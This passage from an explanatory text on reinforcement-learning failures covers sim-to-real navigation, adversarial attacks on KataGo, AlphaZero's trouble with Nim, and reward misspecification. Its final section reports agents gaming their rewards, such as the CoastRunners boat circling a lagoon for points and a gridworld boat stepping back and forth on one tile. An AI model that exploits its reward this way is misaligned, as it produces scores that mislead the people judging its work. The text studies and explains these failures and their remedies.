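Each successive change in the table lowered the score in simulation, but none lowered it in the real home. Policy 2 was trained with the robot camera's narrow view instead of the benchmark's 79-degree view, which made the simulated task harder. For policy 3, the researchers replaced the recognition network with one trained on real photographs. They separately measured how much accuracy such networks lose between simulated and real images, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a network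 finds and outlines objects. A network trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 in simulation to 0.10 on real images, while one trained on real images fell from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 in simulation. A navigation policy acts on hundreds of images in a row, so errors can accumulate.

Policy 4 is policy 3 without the reinforcement learning. Gervet and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulator, exploiting regularities that exist only there. Its benefit in simulation is solid, with the score rising from 48% to 61% across more than a thousand episodes. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of another navigation policy, PIRLNav, from 64.1% to 70.4%, according to the results collected in *Memory Over Maps*. The harm in the real home is much less certain, because policy 3 succeeded once in ten attempts and policy 4 only three times.

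Trying to make a simulator more realistic can also make a policy worse. When Gervet and colleagues trained with a ready-made model of depth-sensor noise, the policy performed less well in the real world, perhaps because the noise did not match that of their camera. They left out random errors in the robot's movements because an earlier study had found that simulating them did harm. They recommend replacing the policy's raw images with an input that differs less between simulator and reality, such as the labelled map.

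### Lost skills or a wrong goal?

The end-to-end policy failed in 46 of its 60 real-home episodes. The robot collided more than 20 times in 18 of those failures and used up its 200 steps in another eight. The remaining 20 ended before either limit, presumably because the robot stopped in the wrong place.

The researchers describe two typical failures besides the collisions. The policy often detected the object but did not stop near it. In one episode the robot had the toilet in view but headed back towards the living room. In other episodes the robot returned to places it had already searched. While looking for a television, for example, it went round the same parts of the kitchen again. Earlier work had also reported the failure to stop in simulation, so real-world conditions cannot be its only cause.

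These are mainly capability failures. An agent that had learned a wrong goal would still find its way around the house, avoid the furniture and arrive somewhere, like the agent that walks to the corner where the target used to stand. This robot bumped into things, circled and stopped at places with no obvious connection. No single alternative goal explains that behaviour. The reward probably isn't the cause either. The sparse reward was for finding the object, and the policy tested in all six homes had never received a reward.

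The evidence for lost competence is not conclusive. A policy that goes past a toilet may have learned to stop at some feature of simulated toilets that real ones lack. If it reliably went to other objects with that feature, goal misgeneralization would be the better description. Nobody tested this by placing such objects in the homes and recording where the robot went. Shah and colleagues suggested testing whether a little further training restores the intended behaviour, but that would have required training in the real homes, and the researchers did none. The collisions and the circling are still much easier to explain as lost competence.

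### Trained navigation models in 2026

The results from 2022 no longer describe what the best systems can do. Some progress has come from taking a large model already trained on images and text and training it further on navigation. The Qwen team at Alibaba built Qwen-RobotNav this way (*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, 2026). Its training set has 15.6 million samples, two million of which show searches for objects.

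Qwen-RobotNav learns these searches by imitating example paths rather than by reinforcement. For each sample, it predicts the next eight points of a path, and training reduces the squared distance between its prediction and the example. If every example led straight to the object, the model would learn to head directly for something whose location it cannot infer. The team therefore generated paths that enter dead ends, turn back and try another branch, as a real search would.

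The model's published scores differ because the Qwen team trained it in different sizes. On HM3D v2, a version of the benchmark with updated labels, the model with 4 billion parameters had a success rate of 75.6%, which the team's own report highlights. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the 71.2% scored by the model with 8 billion. The smaller model also did better on MP3D, an older set of scanned buildings, where it scored 52.2% against 48.8%. The larger model took more direct routes, however, with an SPL of 0.33 on HM3D v2 against 0.31.

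Success drops when the list of possible objects grows. On HM3D-OVON, a benchmark with free-form object names instead of a short fixed list, the smaller model found 57.7% of objects from familiar categories, 60.1% of those named by a synonym of a familiar category, and 53.1% of those from categories reserved for testing. Most of the drop from 75.6% occurs even with familiar categories, so the wider range of objects seems to cause more trouble than the unfamiliarity of some of them.

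### General-purpose models at the controls

Zhou and colleagues instead connected fourteen general-purpose multimodal models, without further training, to a simulated robot with a single colour camera. Each model has one command for looking and one for carrying out a list of simple movements, including tilting the camera and stopping. It gets no depth image, map or position. Its short written instructions are to search the building for the named object, walk up to it and stop there. The model decides when to look, where to go and when it has finished.

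Each model attempted 100 episodes on each of three object-finding benchmarks, and a human volunteer attempted the same episodes through the same interface. The table gives the success rates of the four strongest models and the weakest one. The figures in brackets also count failed episodes in which an object of the right kind was visible shortly before the agent stopped.

| | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
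|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 85% (97%) | 89% (93%) | 71% (85%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% (94%) | 91% (95%) | 66% (89%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% (92%) | 88% (92%) | 69% (88%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% (93%) | 87% (91%) | 63% (85%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% (90%) | 89% (96%) | 62% (86%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% (69%) | 68% (75%) | 41% (66%) |

The best models scored within a few points of the human tester on all three benchmarks, and slightly higher on HM3D v2. With 100 episodes, chance typically moves a score by three to five points, so small differences among the top scores mean little. Each benchmark also had only one human tester, a volunteer with no research background, and another person might have done noticeably better or worse.

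The scoring matters at least as much. A stop counts as a success only if it is close enough to one of the marked viewpoints around a labelled object. Zhou and colleagues accept stops within 1 m of a viewpoint. The original rule allows 0.1 m, which would lower the human tester's success rate on HM3D v1 from 85% to 43%, although the tester reported finding more than 95% of the objects. Published scores for other systems come from each system's own evaluation settings, so they give only a rough indication of the general-purpose models' lead.

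Some apparent failures are due to errors in the benchmark. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in front of a television that nobody had labelled, and the scorer recorded a failure because the nearest accepted viewpoint was 18 m away. In another, it stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but no viewpoint had been marked on that side. The bracketed figures are meant to correct for such cases, but they rely on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, to judge from the last few images whether the object was visible, and no human checked its judgements independently. An object can also be visible from across a room, so the bracketed figures measure finding it more than reaching it.

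Zhou and colleagues did not train the models on navigation, but the vendors may have, possibly on these same benchmarks. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models perform in these buildings than of how they would perform in a building that was in no training set.

Still, a plausible reason these models succeed is that they start with much of what the earlier policies had to learn from simulated houses. They can already recognise a television in an ordinary picture, and their training text covers a great deal about where people keep things. They also keep a record of their earlier observations and decisions during the episode, and none of these abilities had to come from a +1 reward at the end of a successful search.

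The errors that remain are different from those of 2022. Claude Opus 5.5 failed in 63 of its 300 object-finding episodes, and Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures with the help of a model:

| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| An object of the right kind was visible | 39 |
| The search was unfinished | 16 |
| The agent went to a wrong object | 5 |
| The object was unreachable | 2 |
| The category was in dispute | 1 |

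The agent clearly failed to find the right object in only 21 of the 300 episodes, although some of the 39 may have been bad stops.

In a related task, the same model had to follow written directions through a building. In 11 of the 18 failures studied, it settled on a wrong interpretation early and did not correct it. For example, when the directions said to stop at some glass information panes, the model stopped at the first glass display case it reached, 9.5 m from the goal, with 444 of its 500 movements unused. The best model scored 83% on this task, compared with 94% for the human tester.

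The robot that did best in 2022 relied heavily on maps, but maps helped these models less consistently. On the written-directions task, giving Claude Opus 5.5 a map-building tool raised its success rate only from 82.3% to 82.7%. Adding a second tool that suggested places to walk to raised the rate to 88%, though the model was free to ignore the suggestions.

### Back on a physical robot

Zhou and colleagues also ran 31 episodes in which Claude Fable 5 controlled a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. This model is weaker than the leading models in the table. The episodes took place in a laboratory room, its corridor and an office floor, and many of the instructions named a route or a visible object, such as a red ladder. The results therefore cannot be compared with those from the 60 searches in six homes, and the researchers warn against treating them as a success rate because they designed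 the tasks by hand.

The robot handled short tasks well, completing four of the five basic ones and part of the fifth. It also completed all four tasks with a condition attached, such as going to the yellow tape if the statement "1+1 is 3" is false. It failed both tasks that involved counting. In one, it had to turn after passing two pillars, but it lost count and turned after the third.

Other failures came from the robot's body and controls. The movement command reports the movement the model requested, whether or not the robot carried it out. In one episode the robot turned only about 11 degrees instead of the requested 90, and it continued in the wrong direction until someone stopped it. The simulated robot has the same problem, and in one of the written-directions episodes it pushed against a doorway for about a hundred steps while the command reported every movement as completed.

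The camera also sits at the front of the robot, so its images don't show the body behind it. In the first of two episodes with the same start, doorway and target, the model turned while the robot's hindquarters were still in the doorway, and they caught on the wall. In the second, it drove the robot all the way through before turning, and the robot reached the target.

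## KataGo and Nim: errors that self-play leaves uncorrected

The end-to-end robot failed in real homes because they differed from the simulator it was trained in. Go has no such gap, since a match uses the same board and rules as training. Yet even though the reward is correct in both games, a Go program that outplays every professional can lose to an opponent that amateurs beat, and AlphaZero's method largely fails at Nim, whose winning rule can be stated in one sentence.

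### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to defeat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

The new program, called the adversary, trains much as in self-play, except that its opponent is always a frozen copy of KataGo and it learns only from its own turns. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it plans against the moves KataGo is likely to play, even bad ones. In ordinary self-play, a program plans against an opponent like itself. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use its weights directly.

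The researchers started the untrained adversary against early versions of KataGo so that it had some chance of winning. As it began to win, they moved on to later versions, and finally they increased the amount of search KataGo could use.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo trained on, a few enemy stones inside a territory can cancel its points. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. But they trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness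 that has proved much harder to repair.

### Rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The second adversary lets KataGo build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones. Wang and colleagues call this ring a cyclic group. The adversary then captures the entire ring, which usually decides the game.

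For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring. To locate the fault, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network processed both positions similarly up to its 25th layer. In the 26th, a few channels responded very differently to the two positions, and later training on ring positions changed those same channels.

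More search helps KataGo resist the adversary but doesn't fully protect it. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing patch. The adversary used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more. KataGo already plays well above the best humans with 4,096 simulations, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search averages the network's estimates, so it inherits an error that the network makes in nearly every position along a line of play.

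Long training did not remove this weakness, although in theory an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A likely reason is that both sides use the same network. To punish a ring, one copy of KataGo would have to play many moves of a plan that its own network rates as losing, and the random noise in the search seldom produces such a consistent plan. The losses that would correct the network's estimate therefore hardly ever occur. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, stopped making greedy captures because its copies kept punishing them.

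### Beaten by amateurs, copied by an expert

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs, who do not make the mistake it relies on. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. Wang and colleagues treat the cycle as evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness. Without that evidence, its wins might have meant that its training, which used 14% as much computation as KataGo's, was a more efficient way to produce a better Go player.

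One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Other Go programs share the weakness. The expert also beat Leela Zero, another self-taught program, and other people have used rings to defeat several more. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, presumably because it had learned to anticipate KataGo's moves specifically. Wang and colleagues also discuss an earlier attack on a replica of AlphaZero, in which a specially trained opponent won 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

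### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This was enough to stop the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network running 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

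Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two others. In the second, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third addressed a possible weakness in KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

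New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
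| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the second row, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't take one back because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. Another adversary trained against the nine-round network won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Each successive version of KataGo also learned to beat the adversary it trained against, and the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. However, KataGo did not apply what it learned well to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although people find all these rings about equally easy to handle.

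The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining candidate, since playing only equally strong opponents does little to encourage a program to explore. They cannot rule out a more general weakness of deep networks. One proposed remedy is to train the program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself, but they did not test it.

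### Nim and its winning rule

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is not impartial, because White cannot move Black's pieces.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. An even count gives 0 and an odd count gives 1. The resulting row is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 it looks like this:

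| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move loses against perfect play if the nim-sum is all zeros, and can force a win otherwise. Here the twos column is odd, and the player can win by taking two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, with every column even. The opponent must then change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. If the opponent cuts the 5 to 2, for example, the heaps are 1, 4 and 2, and all three columns are odd. Reducing the 4 to 3 makes them even again. A player who restores the all-zero nim-sum every turn will eventually take the last counter.

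### How the experiment went as the board grew

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a heap of 11 and another of 13. The rule gives the right answer for every position, so they used it to check whether the network's value estimate had the correct sign and whether its highest-rated move was a winning one.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value estimate |
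|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Near 50% |

On the five-heap board, only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move, so a network that called every position a win would also score 90%. On the seven-heap board, about 6% of positions are losing, so an accuracy near 50% is worse than always answering "win", unless the test sample was balanced between wins and losses. The network's choice of moves is clearer evidence. It picked winning moves far more often than a random player with five heaps, but hardly any more often with seven.

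Search can fail to correct such errors. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. After more than 4 million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. The network's value estimate after that move was presumably wrong too, since a good value would have led the selection rule to try the move far more often. In a six-heap position where the network gave the wrong move a lower probability, the search came to prefer the winning move within 65,536 simulations.

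Two further experiments tested whether the self-play procedure was at fault. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stores a separate entry for every position. On the five-heap board, the table reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network. In the second, they kept the network but gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This version is so much simpler than Nim that the network's success mainly rules out a bug or an unreadable input. The lookup table's results are better evidence that the network has trouble with the winning rule, though the table can't be scaled up to boards with billions of positions.

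### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every position that can legally arise.

On a Nim board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the winning first move is to take the whole heap of two. A program can memorise that move, but to be an expert on this board it must handle any mixture of remaining heaps. While the heap of two is still there, the right move depends on whether the number of heaps of one is odd or even.

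Zhou and Riis measure progress towards champion level by the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions, and expertise by the network's accuracy. On the larger boards, the rating rose for a while even though accuracy stayed poor. But the rating covers only opponents from the same training run, while the definition of a champion refers to any opponent. KataGo is not even a champion under this definition, because the adversary beats it from an empty board.

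Chess programs have similar gaps, which search usually compensates for. Zhou and Riis set up a chess endgame in which the pawn moves mimic a small game of Nim. The network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong program modelled on AlphaZero, assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move. The search corrected this within three positions. In another position, from a real game, the program examined more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves.

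### Why odd and even are hard to learn

Each column of the nim-sum shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This property, called parity, depends on every part of the input. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no information about who is winning. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are a win for the player to move, but adding a heap of 2 makes the position a loss.

In Go, by contrast, a player who is well ahead on three quarters of the board is probably winning, and a network can start from such partial clues and refine them. Training adjusts weights in small steps, each of which has to improve the predictions a little. But if the digits are random, a prediction of parity that ignores even one of them is no better than a coin toss.

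Self-play also mislabels positions, because weak players often lose from winning ones. In Go, a noisy label still carries some information about which features are good. On parity, however, Zhou and Riis had earlier found that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing, even for inputs of moderate length. Such a network gives the search no useful guidance, so the search produces poor training targets for the network.

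Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, shows that some networks cannot represent the rule, however they are trained. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and their weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited set of values. They can compute only what a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute when it has a fixed number of layers and its size grows only polynomially with the input. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, for inputs of every length. In Nim, when one heap holds two counters and every other heap holds zero or one, the only winning move is to reduce the heap of two to nothing if the number of single counters is even, and to one if it is odd. A network that always found this move would therefore be computing parity.

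This theorem doesn't explain the failure with seven heaps. It covers a restricted kind of network on boards that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out success at any particular size. Zhou and Riis also used a recurrent network, which reads the counters one after another and can, in principle, track whether the count so far is odd or even. Their program could have represented the rule but didn't learn it in training.

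### Showing the network the previous position

The rules of Nim don't depend on past positions, but knowing the previous position can make the nim-sum much easier to calculate. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. Only one heap has changed, so that change alone determines the new nim-sum. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. All three digits differ, so the new nim-sum is 111. The player needs to look at the other heaps only to find one where flipping the same digits is a legal move.

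Riis proves that even the restricted networks can carry out this strategy. In a supervised test with 20 heaps and a million examples, a network given both positions learned to restore the zeros, while one of the same design given only the current position did poorly. An ideal player supplied the correct moves, so the test does not show that self-play would discover them.

The shortcut also works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. A player who starts from an arbitrary position, or who has made one mistake, still has to find a winning move without it. Riis describes two ways to do this, both using more processing time. One reads the heaps in sequence and updates a running nim-sum. The other plays each position out several times under different fixed rules, each of which reveals another digit. Riis did not test whether self-play would learn either method.

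### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested the idea of showing a program past positions in actual self-play, using a different impartial game called Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. The researchers also trained programs for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Computers can solve both games exactly at the sizes used, so the researchers could check each move against a solver.

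The researchers compared standard AlphaZero-style training with two variants. One gave the Chomp network the last three positions. The other added a training penalty for differing from the solver's best moves. Each program played 60 complete games against itself and was also tested on positions reached by random moves.

| Game and training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in random positions |
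|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 61% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, past positions | 48% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, solver's moves | 95% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, past positions | 46% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four, standard | 79% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
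| Connect Four, solver's moves | 85% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

Past positions did not help in Chomp and seem to have hurt performance on the smaller board. Kong and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the Nim result. A move in Nim changes one number, whereas a move in Chomp can remove a large area, and comparing two boards does not reveal a simple rule for the reply.

Supplying the right moves helped a great deal, but this is possible only for games that have already been solved. The program for the 10×11 board comes close to what Zhou and Riis mean by a champion that is not an expert. It made no mistakes in 60 games from the starting position but chose the wrong move in six of 35 random positions.

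On square Chomp boards, standard training produced perfect play in the games the researchers examined. The first player has an easy strategy on these boards. They take the square diagonally next to the top left corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The method can thus learn an exact strategy for an impartial game if the strategy is simple enough.

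Connect Four does not have the structure of Nim, so parity can't account for every gap between strong and perfect play. Wrong training labels may contribute. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player won the self-play game because the opponent erred, so training recorded the position as a win. The program that learned from the solver's moves had slightly more of these wrong labels, 17%, but still played better, so their number alone doesn't determine how well a program learns.

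### Missing experience and difficult rules

KataGo's original blunder seems to come mainly from a lack of experience. Its copies almost never attacked rings in self-play, and a very small amount of training on such positions was enough to stop the first attack. Lack of experience is not the main obstacle in Nim. On five heaps, the lookup table learned more than the network did from the same procedure, and in Riis's supervised test, a million correct examples did not teach the rule to a network that saw one position at a time.

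The best remedy depends on the cause of the error. If a program rarely meets certain positions, its designers can start training games from them or train it against different opponents. If the rule is hard to learn, more games of the same kind may only produce more examples that the network cannot use. Changing the network's input, design or training targets is then more promising.

The later attacks on KataGo suggest that it has some of both problems. Its training had included many rings by 2024, yet it still misjudged new variants, so experience alone had not given it a general way to recognise when a ring is in danger. An amateur can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation. However, nobody has shown that recognising this danger is hard for networks in principle, as has been shown for parity.

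KataGo's error is a capability failure, although it affects only a small part of what the program can do. KataGo lets a ring of its stones be captured because it misjudges who is winning, and losing them serves no obvious goal that it could have learned in place of victory. The other programs did not learn a wrong goal either.

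## The boat race: when the reward asks for the wrong thing

In Go and Nim, the reward is right even when the agent plays poorly. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on the wrong reward in CoastRunners, a computer game about motorboats.

Most people who play CoastRunners understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they used it as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

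The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

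### When circling beats finishing

In an invented boat race, the finish line is 40 steps from the start, and reaching it gives +20 and ends the episode. To get the boat moving in the right direction, the designers place a target on the course four steps from the start. Each hit gives +1, and the target reappears quickly enough that a boat circling there can hit it every four steps.

A boat that races hits the target once, at step 4, and finishes at step 40. Its return is

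$$G_{\text{race}} = \gamma^3 + 20\,\gamma^{39}$$

A boat that circles until the episode ends after $T$ steps (a multiple of four) gets

$$G_{\text{circle}} = \gamma^3 + \gamma^7 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \gamma^3\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{4}}$$

or simply $T/4$ if there is no discounting.

| Discount rate $\gamma$ | Racing | Circling, 60 steps | Circling, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 21.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
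| 0.99 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| 0.95 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

With little or no discounting, racing earns more reward than circling only in short episodes. Without discounting, the two earn the same reward in an 84-step episode. Heavier discounting favours circling because the finish is 40 steps away, while the first hits come almost at once. In a 60-step episode, circling becomes the better policy when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.966. Designers often choose the episode length and discount factor for technical reasons, such as keeping the critic's estimates stable, without meaning to change what the agent should do.

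A bigger prize for finishing is only a partial fix. Without discounting, circling earns more than any fixed prize if the episode is long enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even endless circling is worth only about 24.6, so a prize above 35 makes racing the better choice at any episode length. But to set the prize correctly, the designers must know about every profitable loop, and the researchers at OpenAI had not foreseen the lagoon.

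A boat that can also observe the time can earn a higher return than either policy in the table. In a 60-step episode without discounting, it can hit the target six times and then cross the finish line at the last moment, for a return of 26. It finishes far more slowly than it could, so a boat that completes the race may still be exploiting the reward.

### Why designers add rewards along the way

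Without the target, the boat would get no reward until it crossed the finish line. An untrained agent that moved forwards or backwards at random would get there within 60 steps only about once in several million episodes. It would learn nothing from the other episodes, because they would all return 0.

Animal trainers have the same problem. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The dog may never do this by chance, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. This is called shaping, and reinforcement-learning researchers use the term for any extra reward meant to guide an agent towards the task. The distance-based reward for agents searching a house is one example.

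A dog trainer can stop rewarding trips to the closet once the dog has learned the next step, but a reward function usually stays the same throughout training, so the agent can keep collecting the rewards for early steps.

### Which added rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designers first choose a potential, a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, much as a map gives each place a height. They then add to the reward for every move from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

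$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward by moving uphill and loses it by coming back down. By the theorem, adding this kind of reward does not change which policies are best.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second step subtracts $\Phi(s_1)$, which discounting turns into $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens at every later state, so only the two ends of the episode remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the new return $G'$ for an episode of $N$ steps as

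$$G' = G + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state, but it can influence where the episode ends, so $\Phi(s_N)$ could change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gets 990 at the exit with no reward and about 110 at the other. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out, fixes the problem.

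In the invented race, the designers can apply the theorem by giving the target a potential of 1 and every other place a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the boat gets 0.99 for hitting the target and loses 1 on the next step, when it leaves. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.99 and exactly cancels the gain. If the episode ends just as the boat hits the target, the potential there counts as zero and the last hit earns nothing. The circling boat therefore earns 0 in total, however long it circles. The racing boat still earns the discounted prize for finishing, 13.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$ or 2.7 with $\gamma = 0.95$, so racing now earns more than circling in every cell of the table.

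This repair also removes the gain from waiting, but it doesn't give the boat a reason to finish sooner. Without discounting, a boat that crosses the line at step 60 earns the same 20 as one that crosses at step 40, because the original reward didn't depend on speed and the theorem preserves that reward's faults as well as its merits.

A potential at a single point also gives the boat little guidance for the rest of the course. A potential that rises all the way to the finish is better. Ng and colleagues tested this on grids where every step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was a rough estimate of the return still to come, based on the distance to the goal, and it shortened learning substantially. An exact estimate would work even better, but designers who had one would have little need to train the agent.

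A poor potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows why for Q-learning, which learns to estimate the return of each action in each state. Adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A poor potential is therefore a bad first guess, which the agent can correct with experience.

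The theorem also has a converse, which is that adding rewards that do not come from a potential changes the best policy in some environments. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse. Such rewards can still be harmless in other environments. In the invented race, for example, the plain +1 target is harmless if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the prize for finishing is above 35.

The theorem explains failures that predate it. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards its destination but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the destination.

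*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a badly designed shaping reward. That explains only part of the problem, because in OpenAI's account the targets supplied the whole reward. If the researchers had turned the targets into potential-based bonuses and changed nothing else, a boat that raced would have earned the same as one that circled. To favor racing, they would also have had to add a reward for finishing.

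### Telling a wrong reward from a wrong goal

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes small test environments in which the difference between these faults can be measured. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent trains on, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the researchers actually want. The environment tests for a misspecified reward if the two functions differ, but if they are identical, any failure must have another cause.

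One environment is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and the performance function measures its progress around the track over 100 steps. A boat that steps back and forth on one arrow tile gets as many points as a boat that sails around the track. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, and both learned to go back and forth, which earned them a high reward but a poor performance score.

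Making the arrow bonuses potential-based would not be enough here either. A full lap returns the boat to its starting tile, so the bonuses for a lap would cancel, just as they do when the boat steps back and forth. The designers would need a separate reward for completed laps.

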